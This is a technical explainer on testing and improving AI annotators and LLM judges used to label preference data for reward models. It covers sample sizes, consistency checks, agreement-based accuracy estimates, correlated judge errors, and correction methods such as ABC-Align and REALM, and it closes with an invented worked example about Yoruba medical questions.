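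Liu, Cai and colleagues were worried about paid annotators who work carelessly. They used a reward model to help choose their golden questions, which revealed annotators' behaviour better than ordinary attention checks in an experiment with paid participants. An AI annotator's problem may instead be a lack of accounting knowledge. A weak annotator will probably judge a pair correctly if a reward model can easily separate the two answers. A better test pair is one that an expert can judge with certainty but a model can't easily separate, such as the two lease answers once an accountant has marked them.

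Test pairs should also come from the data that the annotator will label, because Sun and colleagues showed that an annotator's accuracy falls when the answers are closer in quality, even if its skill stays the same. If the annotator scores the policy's answers during training, developers need to repeat the test as those answers change.

A developer can also have the annotator answer the test questions itself and grade its answers against the experts' solutions, because judges often misjudge answers to questions they cannot answer themselves. A low score on a subject doesn't prove that the annotator's verdicts there are wrong, but it shows where to spend money on more test pairs.

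### How large the test has to be

If an annotator gets a share a of n test pairs right, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(a × (1 − a) / n)

| Test pairs | Margin at 81% accuracy |
|---|---|
| 20 | ±17 points |
| 50 | ±11 points |
| 100 | ±8 points |
| 400 | ±4 points |
| 1,000 | ±2 points |

An annotator that gets 81 pairs out of 100 right has a true accuracy between about 73% and 89%. That range may be precise enough for the dataset as a whole, but the sample gives almost no information about the annotator's accuracy on lease questions. If lease questions make up 2% of the prompts, a random sample of 100 will contain two on average, and 13% of such samples will contain none.

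The developer could commission 20 lease pairs. If the annotator gets eight right, its estimated accuracy on leases is 40%, plus or minus 21 points, or between 19% and 61%. A reward model learns the wrong ordering when accuracy is below 50%, and this range is too wide to show whether the annotator's accuracy is that low. Reducing the margin to 10 points would take more than 90 lease pairs.

Difficulty and language need the same treatment as subject, and the groups multiply quickly. With many small groups, some will look bad by chance. An annotator that is 81% accurate in each of 30 subjects, tested on 20 pairs per subject, has about an even chance of scoring 60% or lower in at least one. It makes sense to choose the groups before looking at the results, and to treat a bad score as a reason to test that subject again with new pairs.

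A judge that scores single answers needs to be tested on many wrong answers, because false positives are the errors that a policy is most likely to exploit. If 80 of the 100 test answers are correct, only 20 are left for measuring the false positive rate. A judge that accepts four of those 20 has an estimated false positive rate of 20%, plus or minus 18 points.

### What a judge's contradictions reveal

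A developer can test an annotator for contradictions without gold labels by swapping the order of the answers, running the same prompt several times, or checking whether it prefers A to B and B to C but C to A.

When a judge reverses its verdict after a swap, one of the two verdicts must be wrong and the other right. So if it has to choose a winner every time, and it reverses itself on a share d of the pairs, its average accuracy over the two orders lies between

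d/2 and 1 − d/2

A swap test, which shows a judge each pair of responses in both orders, can show that the judge is bad but not that it is good. A judge that reverses its preference on 30% of pairs is at most 85% accurate, but one that never reverses its preference could have any accuracy from zero to 100%.

Repeating the prompt also fails to distinguish a judge that is usually right from one that is usually wrong. If a judge picks the better of two answers with probability c each time, two runs agree with probability c² + (1 − c)², which is 82% whether c is 0.9 or 0.1. Testing for cycles (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A) won't catch a judge that always prefers the longer answer, because sorting answers by length never produces a cycle. A judge's stated confidence can identify its guesses, but a judge that firmly believes expense equals cash paid will be confident in the wrong answers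 that belief produces.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark that tests judges with consistency checks and uses no human labels. It has 650 questions with six answers each, and the judge compares all 15 pairs of answers to a question in both orders. One score is the share of pairs on which the judge gives conflicting verdicts in the two orders. The other is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change for all of them to fit a single ranking. In the easy version, six models of very different ability wrote the answers. In the hard version, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six, which is closer to RLAIF.

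The judges were about three times as inconsistent on the hard version. Even the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, contradicted themselves in nearly a quarter of the hard cases. More consistent models also tended to judge better overall. Across 13 models, consistency had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with results on LLMBar and 0.9 with results on RewardBench 2, two benchmarks that have correct labels. However, some of the 650 questions came from RewardBench 2.

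A generally weak model tends to be both inconsistent and wrong, which would explain those correlations. The correlations are much weaker evidence of how well a particular model knows a particular subject. Feng and colleagues gave the same test to people, who contradicted themselves on a third of the pairs in the harder tasks, more often than GPT-5 did. They conclude that human labels may not be a reliable gold standard. That may be fair for chat, but an annotator who wavers between two similar answers can still be competent in a subject such as lease accounting.

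The researchers also found that judges contradicted themselves 16% less when they first wrote their own rubric for the question. But if the rubric included the rule that expense equals cash paid, the verdicts would become more consistent without becoming more correct.

### Rating the risk of each verdict

A developer who can pay experts to check only a tenth of the labels has to choose which ones to check. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) combines several warning signs into a risk score for each verdict, without using gold labels. A panel of judges votes on two answers, and the score estimates how likely the majority is to be wrong compared with other verdicts in the dataset. The method fits a statistical model to the probabilities the judges state, and predicts each judge's verdict from the other judges' verdicts.

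The risk goes up if the panel as a whole is close to undecided, if judges are unsure or their confidence conflicts with what the rest of the panel predicts, or if verdicts shift when the order of the answers or the rubric changes. The method turns each sign into a percentile, z, and combines them:

risk = 1 − [(1 − z₁) × (1 − z₂) × (1 − z₃)]^(1/3)

In one example, every judge on the panel chose the same answer, but human voters had preferred the other. A developer who looked only at the panel's vote would have accepted the verdict. The first two signs were unremarkable, at the 65th and 48th percentiles, but the verdicts were about as sensitive to order as any in the dataset, which raised the risk score to 0.97.

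| Benchmark | Error rate, all verdicts | Error rate, half with the lowest risk |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (votes on chat answers) | 34.3% | 19.5% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions) | 23.0% | 6.2% |
| HaluEval (made-up facts) | 19.4% | 7.9% |
| LLMBar (following instructions) | 37.1% | 23.8% |
| LLMEval² (mixed prompts) | 21.0% | 16.0% |

The score beat four simpler measures of uncertainty on all five benchmarks, and it would help an expert with limited time. But nearly a quarter of the safest-looking verdicts were still wrong on LLMBar, whose creators deliberately made the worse answer look appealing in some pairs. On this benchmark, the judges' average confidence separated right verdicts from wrong ones no better than chance (AUROC 0.50).

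The score is also relative, so half of the verdicts always count as the lowest-risk half, even if the panel knows nothing about the subject. If every judge confidently picks the $3,000 answer regardless of the order and the rubric, all three signs stay low. Ba and colleagues warn that a low score doesn't guarantee a correct verdict, particularly when the judges share systematic errors.

### Working out accuracy from agreement

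With three judges, a developer can sometimes work out how accurate each one is without knowing a single correct answer. If two judges with accuracies a₁ and a₂ make their mistakes independently, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = a₁ × a₂ + (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂)

Suppose the three judges have accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Then they agree at these rates:

Judges 1 and 2: 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74
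Judges 1 and 3: 0.63 + 0.03 = 0.66
Judges 2 and 3: 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62

The developer sees only the agreement rates. A little algebra shows that

2 × agreement − 1 = (2a₁ − 1) × (2a₂ − 1)

so the three rates become 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two that involve judge 1 and dividing by the one that doesn't cancels out the other judges:

(2a₁ − 1)² = (0.48 × 0.32) / 0.24 = 0.64

The square root is 0.8, so a₁ is 0.9. The same steps recover 0.8 and 0.7 for the other two.

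This version assumes balanced classes (the right answer is A as often as B), symmetric errors (a judge is as accurate when A is right as when B is right), and independent errors (one judge's mistake on a pair doesn't make another's more likely). Developers can largely meet the first two assumptions by assigning the names A and B at random and shuffling the order separately for each judge, but no shuffling can make the errors independent.

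Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a more general method in 1979. It first treats the majority vote as the correct label and estimates how often each judge makes each kind of mistake. It then revises the labels, giving more weight to judges that seem more accurate, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing. Because it estimates separate error rates for each correct label, it doesn't require balanced classes or symmetric errors, but the judges' errors must still be independent.

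The method also needs a lot of data, because for ratings on a five-point scale it keeps a table of 25 error rates for each judge. In *AGORA*, Ahn (2026) found that with 50 items, 86% of the cells in these tables had fewer than five observations. Ahn's alternative uses five numbers per judge, one of which measures how closely the judge's ratings follow the quality implied by the panel's combined ratings. Across 14 judges, the resulting weights had rank correlations of 0.65 to 0.82 with how well each judge matched human ratings of summaries, dialogue and translations. Agreement among judges can therefore identify the weaker ones fairly well, at least on tasks that most of the panel can do.

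### Which way round?

0.64 also has a negative square root, −0.8, which would make judge 1's accuracy 0.1. Judges with accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 agree with each other exactly as often as judges with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, so agreement rates alone don't show whether a panel is competent or usually wrong.

Most methods settle this by assuming that the panel is mostly right. Ahn allows only positive weights. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, which learns a reward model together with a trust value for each annotator, depends on reliable annotators outnumbering consistently wrong ones. When they did in its simulations, it found the correct direction about 99% of the time.

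The assumption about the majority may not be true on lease questions. Suppose two judges always pick the $3,000 answer, and a third, which knows the accounting rule, always picks the $7,875 one, so the first two always agree with each other and never with the third. The formula allows two solutions, and the assumption leads to the wrong one, in which the judge that knows accounting is always wrong.

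A few gold pairs are enough to show whether a judge is usually right or usually wrong. A judge that is right 90% of the time will get at least three out of five gold pairs right 99% of the time. Even a judge that is usually wrong can be useful once this is known, because a developer can reverse its verdicts. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) proves that a judge with an accuracy of 0.3 carries as much information as one with 0.7 if its errors are independent. But the gold pairs have to cover each subject, because five pairs about summaries don't show whether a judge is usually right about leases.

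### When judges make the same mistakes

Shared errors do more damage than a wrong sign because nothing in the results looks odd. Take the same three judges, but let lease questions make up 10% of the data, and let all three judges get every one of them wrong. The agreement rates rise to 0.766, 0.694 and 0.658, and the formula gives these estimates:

| Judge | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
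| 1 | 81% | 90.4% |
| 2 | 72% | 82.9% |
| 3 | 63% | 74.0% |

Without the lease questions, the estimates would have been 90%, 80% and 70%. Every judge gets those questions wrong, yet adding them slightly raised all three estimates. A gold test of 100 pairs would put judge 1's accuracy at about 81%, plus or minus 8 points, which is just precise enough to show that the estimate of 90.4% is too high.

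The formula can overestimate accuracy even when the judges share no misconception, if they all do badly on the same prompts. Suppose each of three judges is right 95% of the time on 70% of the prompts and 40% of the time on the rest, and their errors are independent within each group. Each judge's true accuracy is 78.5%, but the formula gives 88%.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far real judges depart from independence. Nine models from seven companies read 1,000 pairs of sentences and said whether the first implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. The correct label was the most common choice among 100 people. Two judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. A formula from survey sampling converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes, where k is the number of judges:

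effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

With the same average correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would give no more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6 votes.

The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, while the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. If the judges' errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected under independence. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with an expected rate of about 0.02%. The Dawid-Skene method scored 70.7%, slightly below the plain majority vote.

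Some of those sentences are ambiguous, so a judge that disagrees with the crowd isn't always wrong. But when Kohli kept only the 179 items on which at least 80% of people agreed, the number of effective votes rose only to 2.67. On RewardBench, where the judges choose between two answers, the number was 1.99. Using models from different companies didn't solve the problem, as the two judges in each of the three pairs with the most similar errors came from different companies.

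Newer models are more accurate but share more of their remaining errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 preference pairs. Each model judged 91% to 93% of the pairs correctly, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so the three judges provided only 1.4 effective votes. For a panel of ten weaker judges, made from five small open-weight models with two prompts each, the error correlation was 0.21 on a larger set, and the panel provided 3.5 effective votes.

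A panel with more effective votes can still be less accurate. A mixed panel of 11 strong and weak judges had 3.8 effective votes but was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the majority vote of the three strong models. Effective votes measure how much evidence the judges' agreement provides, so a developer still has to measure accuracy separately.

Low correlation can be misleading too. Hossain and colleagues simulated a blind spot in part of the ten-judge panel by reversing the reference labels on pairs where the judges with the most position bias had disagreed with the original label. With 20% of the labels reversed, the correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the number of effective votes rose from 3.4 to 6.0. The panel looked more independent, but its majority was wrong on nearly all of the affected pairs.

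Developers can also overestimate their evidence if they treat the 1,000 votes from ten judges on 100 pairs as 1,000 independent observations. In up to 28% of the comparisons Hossain and colleagues ran, a test that counted every vote found a significant difference between two sets of answers, while a test that counted each pair once did not. They recommend using a small trusted set to estimate the judges' accuracy and find their shared errors. Their own methods for choosing a voting rule needed about 100 trusted labels.

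### How far a few gold labels can stretch

A developer who needs some gold labels may want to collect very few and have a cheap judge label the rest. Debiasing methods use the gold labels to measure the judge's bias and then subtract it. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of a model's 10,000 answers. On 100 of these, experts accept 90 and the judge accepts 80, so the judge is ten points too harsh. The corrected estimate of the model's accuracy is 90%.

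The correction is right on average however bad the judge is, but its precision depends on how closely the judge's scores follow the true ones. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, proved that an unbiased method can stretch the gold labels by a factor of at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the true scores. They also proved that if the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the model's answers, ρ² is at most one half. The factor is then at most 2, so 100 gold labels do the work of 200 at best, even with millions of free verdicts from the judge.

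Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right and a judge makes 100 mistakes in marking them. At best, the judge rejects all 100 wrong answers, and its mistakes are 100 correct answers that it also rejects. Half of the 200 answers it rejects are then correct, ρ² is 0.44, and the factor is 1.8. If the judge instead accepts 50 wrong answers and rejects 50 correct ones, the factor drops to 1.25. If it accepts every answer, it is still right 90% of the time but saves nothing.

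In experiments on MMLU and the chat benchmark MT-Bench, using a judge could usually reduce the number of gold labels needed by less than a factor of two, and often by much less. With yes-or-no scores, the reduction exceeded a factor of two only when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Dorner and colleagues also show that the limit on this reduction rises as the judge improves relative to the model it evaluates. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could reduce the number of gold labels needed by up to a factor of four.

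Using one AI judge to audit another can at most halve the number of gold labels a developer needs, if the auditor is no more accurate than the annotator. For example, measuring an annotator's accuracy to within four percentage points takes about 370 gold labels if the annotator is right 81% of the time, and such an auditor can't reduce this below 185. It reduces the number by less if it shares the annotator's misconceptions.

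The theorem covers unbiased methods that sample answers at random. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that does slightly better by accepting some bias. It estimates the judge's error rates together with the model's failure rate, and keeps the error rates within a range that is plausible given the gold labels. For example, if the judge accepts four of 20 wrong answers, the method keeps the judge's false positive rate between about 13% and 33%. This reduced the mean squared error of the estimated failure rate by up to 9% compared with simpler methods. Fitting separate error rates for different levels of judge confidence reduced it by up to about 30%, with the largest gains when there were few gold labels.

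Developers most need these savings when they evaluate a new frontier model. But such a model is probably better than the available judges at much of what it does, so evaluating it takes nearly as many expert labels as it would without a judge. Dorner and colleagues allow for exceptions, such as tasks where checking is much easier than answering, or where there is plenty of data for training a specialised judge, but lease accounting is probably not one of them. If a policy has become better at lease accounting than its annotator is at judging it, then to measure how good the policy is, its developer will still need at least half as many marks from accountants as it would without the annotator.

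## How to get better labels when the annotator is weak

A developer who finds that an annotator is right on only 40% of lease pairs can replace it with a stronger model. This is often the best remedy, but the stronger model may cost many times more, as GPT-6.1 did compared with Jev. When the policy is a leading model, there may be no stronger annotator. The developer can instead give the annotator the knowledge it lacks, have people label some of the pairs, or change how the reward model learns from the labels.

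### Giving the annotator the missing knowledge

An expert's reference answer supplies the knowledge the annotator lacks, and it corrected most of GPT-4o's verdicts on the finance questions. However, the experts spent about an hour on each question and its solution. The expert time per label falls if the policy writes many answers to each prompt, because the same reference answer can be used to judge every pair. For example, eight answers make 28 pairs.

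A weak annotator can use search engines and programs to check what it doesn't know. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) built an annotator that does this in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* A language model first decides which tools would help with each answer, and if none would, the system falls back on an ordinary annotator. The fact-checking tool splits an answer into single claims, rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone, and searches the web for support. Another tool runs code and can write extra tests for it. The team added a third tool, which uses code to check mathematics, because the general code tool had worked poorly on mathematics in early trials. A language model then reads the results and chooses an answer.

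To test the fact checker, the team had GPT-4o mini write pairs of long factual answers and inserted errors into one answer of each pair. With a simple prompt, GPT-4o chose the answer without inserted errors 63% of the time without tools and 81% with them. Non-expert people chose it 77% of the time, excluding pairs they called ties. But with a longer prompt, which asks GPT-4o to write its own answer before judging, it reached 78% without tools and only 80% with them. Apparently GPT-4o could already recall many of the facts when prompted to do so. Search should help more when the annotator can't recall the facts, but this test provides little evidence about that case. Across factual, coding and mathematics tasks, Findeis and colleagues found that tools helped in many cases but not all.

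On the lease question, running code would confirm the arithmetic in both answers, even though one answer is wrong. A search could find the rule in IFRS 16, but the annotator would still have to apply it. The fact checker also relies on a language model to interpret the search results, so an annotator that confuses cash with expense might read the right page and still give the same label.

Proof checkers verify every step of a formal proof, which leaves the annotator much less to judge. Someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the original question, and few questions outside mathematics and software have a formal statement.

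### Bringing in people

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million preference pairs from public datasets and kept 26 million. People labelled a small gold set, and language models labelled other pairs using similar human-labelled pairs as examples. The team then relabelled the gold set in several ways and measured how often the new labels matched the originals.

| Who labelled the pairs | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
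|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| Models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| Models with human curation and similar labelled pairs | 93% | 84% |

These figures measure agreement with people who could use search engines and leading language models. Labels produced with the same aids may match the gold labels partly because they contain the same mistakes. The examples in the last row come from the gold set, so the models could learn the gold set's conventions from them as well as its correct verdicts.

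The effect on reward models is better evidence. In one round, adding pairs filtered only by models raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human curation raised it by 2.3. Over eight rounds, the full method reached 83, while a version without human guidance levelled off at about 74.

In a separate comparison, human annotators also did better with help. When they saw only the conversation and the two answers, their labels improved the reward model by 0.4 points. Adding written guidelines for each pair raised the gain to 1.1 points, and adding search engines and AI assistants raised it to 3.2. So hiring people is not enough if they are no more competent in the subject than the model.

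The labels cost between $0.10 and $0.70 each, and annotators spent at most five minutes on a pair, which is too little money and time to get an accountant's considered opinion. Liu, Zeng and colleagues say that, short of paying experts, using models with tools was the only practical way to label pairs that only a specialist could judge. They also prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those that annotators couldn't decide. Over 95% of the data is in English, so the results provide almost no evidence about languages such as Yoruba.

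### Deciding which pairs people should label

If experts can label only some of the pairs, the annotator can abstain on those it is unsure about and pass them to an expert. Ba and colleagues' risk scores suggest how much this could help if experts relabelled half of the verdicts and made no mistakes. On MMLU, where 23% of the verdicts were wrong, relabelling a random half would leave 11.5% wrong, and relabelling the riskiest half would leave 3.1%. On LLMBar, whose wrong answers can look appealing, the error rate would fall from 37% to about 19% with a random half and 12% with the riskiest half.

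But an annotator won't pass on the pairs that it gets confidently wrong, so experts should also label a random sample from each subject.

The Skywork pipeline looks for trouble in a different way, starting from the reward model's mistakes on human-labelled pairs. For each gold pair, let p be the probability that the reward model gives to the correct verdict. If p is 0.5 or less, the pipeline retrieves the eight most similar pairs from the unlabelled pool. Otherwise it retrieves

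8 × (1 − p), rounded up

so a gold pair with a p of 0.6 brings in four new pairs, and one with a p of 0.95 brings in one. Language models label the new pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt. This can find confident mistakes, because it compares the reward model with people instead of asking the annotator how sure it is. But the gold set has to contain some lease questions to begin with.

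### Correcting the bias with a few trusted labels

Suppose a developer has 50 labels from experts and 5,000 from an AI annotator. A reward model trained on the 50 alone will be unreliable, but if the developer pools all the labels, the annotator's mistakes will outweigh the experts' corrections. *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the expert-labelled pairs to estimate how the annotator's labels skew training, then corrects for some or all of that effect.

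The method works on gradients, which give the direction and size of the change that the labels would make to the model. At each step it computes three of them:

H = gradient from the trusted pairs, with the experts' labels
T = gradient from the same pairs, with the annotator's labels
L = gradient from a larger batch of other pairs, with the annotator's labels

It then combines them:

update = T + a × (H − T) + b × (L − T)

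H − T measures the annotator's bias, because H and T use the same pairs and differ only in their labels. L − T is zero on average, because L and T both use the annotator's labels and differ only in which pairs were in the batch. Including L − T makes the update less noisy because it brings in the larger batch.

For example, suppose the experts' labels would lower the weight that a reward model puts on tidiness by 2 (H = −2), the annotator's labels on the same pairs would raise it by 1 (T = 1), and the annotator's labels on the larger batch would raise it by 1.2 (L = 1.2).

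| a | b | Update | What it uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −2.0 | Experts' labels only |
| 0 | 1 | +1.2 | Annotator's labels on the larger batch only |
| 1 | 1 | −1.8 | Larger batch, with the full correction |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.3 | Larger batch, with half the correction |

Earlier methods of this kind always apply the full correction. This removes the bias on average, but the correction comes from very few pairs and is therefore noisy, and more AI labels can't reduce that noise below a certain level. Frankel and colleagues allow a partial correction, which leaves some bias in exchange for less noise. With a very large number of AI labels, the best value is

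a = B² / (B² + S/n)

where B is the size of the bias, n is the number of trusted pairs, and S is the noise that each trusted pair adds and the annotator's label on it can't predict. If B² is 0.01 and S is 1, the best a is 0.33 with 50 trusted pairs and 0.83 with 500. With 50 pairs, the expected squared error is 0.0067, compared with 0.02 for the full correction and 0.01 for none. Developers don't know B or S in practice, so the method adjusts a and b during training using estimates from each batch.

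The team first tested the method on simulated answers with 20 features, whose true score was a weighted sum of those features. The simulated annotator used slightly wrong weights, always shifted in the same direction, so its errors were systematic. With 50 trusted pairs and 5,000 AI-labelled ones, the method nearly matched training on the AI labels alone when the bias was small. As the bias grew, accuracy fell gradually.

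The researchers then trained part of a reward model on real preference data, keeping the original labels for 5% of the pairs, or about 4,000. Four other reward models of varying quality acted as the annotator for the rest. They disagreed with people mostly on style, such as length and formatting. The table gives the accuracy of the resulting reward models.

| Annotator's agreement with people | Trusted labels only | All labels pooled | Full correction | ABC-Align |
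|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

Pooling hurts once the annotator is weak enough, and the correction prevents this. The last row is hard to explain because its annotator was a randomly initialised model that agreed with people no more often than a coin toss, yet its labels seem to have added five points. The labels may have limited overfitting, or the gain may be partly chance, as the results include no margins of error. Most of the team's other experiments used randomly flipped labels, which are easier to correct.

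The method also corrects only the bias that shows up in the trusted pairs, and a random sample of 50 may well contain no lease questions. Adding lease pairs to the trusted set would help, but the method assumes that the trusted pairs are a random sample of all pairs. A developer who adds them should therefore correct lease questions separately or give the extra pairs less weight.

### Changing the training

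Label smoothing is the simplest method for limiting the damage from wrong labels when there are no trusted ones. It replaces each hard label with a soft one, such as 90% for the winner and 10% for the loser. The loss on that pair is then lowest when the winner scores log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2 points, above the loser. This stops a single bad label from making the reward model extremely confident. But if the annotator always prefers the $3,000 answer, that answer still ends up about 2.2 points ahead.

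A bolder approach is to reverse the labels that look wrong. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) trained ten reward models on the human preferences in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in a different order for each model, and averaged the score gap between the preferred and rejected answers in each pair. For about a quarter of the pairs the average was negative, meaning that the models on average scored the rejected answer higher even though they had been trained on the opposite label. On separate validation data, GPT-4 agreed with 96% of the labels in the 500 pairs with the highest gaps and only 16% in the 500 with the lowest. Reversing the labels of the pairs with the lowest gaps improved reward model training.

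Reversing labels that conflict with the reward models' preferences works when most labels on similar pairs are right. Suppose an annotator picks an incorrect answer, $3,000, in 90 of 100 pairs about a lease. The reward models learn to prefer that answer, so the ten correct labels look wrong. Reversing those ten would make all 100 labels wrong.

#### Weighting annotators by skill

When several annotators share the work, training can try to find out which of them to trust. In *REALM* (2026), Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues treat each label as a mixture of the model's own prediction and a random guess:

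P(label) = β × P(model predicts that label) + (1 − β) / K

K is the number of possible labels and β is the annotator's skill, between 0 and 1. Training estimates the model and every annotator's β together. An annotator whose labels the model can't predict gets a low β and has little influence. For preference pairs, K is 2 and the formula is equivalent to randomly flipping labels at a rate of (1 − β)/2, so a β of 0.6 means 20% of labels are flipped.

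The method worked well when annotators differed in skill. On Wikipedia comments that crowd workers had labeled as personal attacks or not, it raised accuracy from 84.7% to 92.4%, compared with 96.3% for training on gold labels. It made almost no difference on a dataset labeled by trained raters who were similar to one another in quality. All of these tests used classification tasks, not preference data, and models of up to 780 million parameters.

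One simulation used two-choice questions about everyday physics and three annotators, one who was right 90% of the time and two who were right 10% of the time. Most of the labels were wrong, and ordinary training with the largest model reached 26% accuracy. *REALM* reached 76%, close to the 78% from correct labels. The labels alone gave no reason to trust the accurate annotator over the other two, so the method probably worked because of what the model already knew. *REALM* gained only one percentage point with the smallest model, which barely beat guessing even with correct labels.

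Ghiasvand and colleagues point out that a single β can't describe an annotator who is good at some questions and bad at others. The annotator in the earlier example is right 95% of the time on 70% of prompts and 40% of the time on the rest. Its overall accuracy of 78.5% corresponds to a β of 0.57. The right value would be 0.90 on the familiar prompts and −0.20 on the others, though the model doesn't allow a negative β. Training with 0.57 would therefore give too little weight to labels on the familiar prompts and too much to the rest.

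An extended version gives each annotator a separate β for each task, if the developer knows which task each prompt belongs to. That could help with leases if another annotator, or the model being trained, understands them. But skill is hard to estimate when there are only two possible labels. In the physics simulation, the annotator who was right 90% of the time got a β of 0.28 instead of the correct 0.80. And if one AI model labels the whole dataset, there are no other annotators to compare it with.

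*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong et al., 2026) uses several human labels for each pair. It estimates each annotator's reliability with a version of the Dawid-Skene method, drops pairs that look like ties, and trains with DPO, giving more weight to pairs on which reliable annotators agree. If five equally reliable annotators all choose the same answer, the pair gets a weight of 0.88, and if they split three to two, it gets 0.51. This method raised one model's win rate on a set of hard prompts from 43.7% to 46.6%, according to an AI judge. Removing the pairs with the least confident annotators achieved 45.2%, so the full method added only 1.4 points over this simpler filter.

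Weighting labels by agreement makes sense when disagreement is a sign of error. If a developer used it with a panel of models that all confuse cash with expense, the wrong lease labels would get the highest possible weight. Reversing suspect labels and estimating skill have a similar weakness. Both look for labels that conflict with the rest of the data or with what the model has learned, so they may miss a misconception that runs through the whole dataset.

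### Choosing remedies for one project

Suppose a health charity is training an assistant to answer medical questions in Yoruba. A cheap AI annotator has labelled 10,000 pairs, made from five pairs for each of 2,000 prompts. Clinicians who speak Yoruba label 100 test pairs of each kind of question, and translators put the test pairs into English so that the annotator can judge both versions. The results, which are invented, look like this:

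| Kind of question | Pairs in the dataset | Accuracy in English | Accuracy in Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|
| General health advice | 3,000 | 88% | 86% |
| Drug doses | 3,000 | 90% | 70% |
| Care during pregnancy | 2,000 | 42% | 40% |
| Local clinics and remedies | 2,000 | 55% | 54% |

The labels for general advice need the least work. If the clinicians find no pattern in the errors, the charity can keep these labels and collect more. With random errors at this rate, it needs only about twice as much data as it would with correct labels.

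The annotator has the medical knowledge to judge drug doses but can't apply much of it in Yoruba. The charity could try a stronger model for these pairs, or first translate them into English with a good translation system. Translation should preserve doses better than tone. The 100 test pairs will show whether either option works.

The annotator does equally badly on pregnancy questions in English, so its problem is with the medicine rather than the language. It may have learned outdated advice, for example. More labels would only reinforce the wrong advice in the reward model, and reversing every verdict would still leave 40% of them wrong. The charity should pay clinicians to write reference answers instead. At 15 minutes for each of the 400 prompts, this takes 100 hours, compared with 167 hours to label all 2,000 pairs at five minutes each. The charity can also use the references to judge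 the policy's new answers. But the clinicians should start with the test pairs so that the charity can check that the annotator follows the references, since an annotator with a firm misconception may override a correct one.

On pairs about local clinics and remedies, the annotator is close to guessing in both languages. Search may not help much if little of this information is online. Even if the errors were random, labels that are right 54% of the time would require more than 150 times as much data as correct ones. People with local knowledge should label these pairs, which would take another 167 hours. If the charity can't afford that, it should leave the pairs out, because a near-random annotator may still favour longer or more confidently worded answers.

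The whole plan takes 300 hours of experts' time, including 33 for the test, while labelling every pair by hand would take 833. The charity could also use the test labels as trusted labels for ABC-Align, but it would then need new test labels to check whether the reward model had improved.
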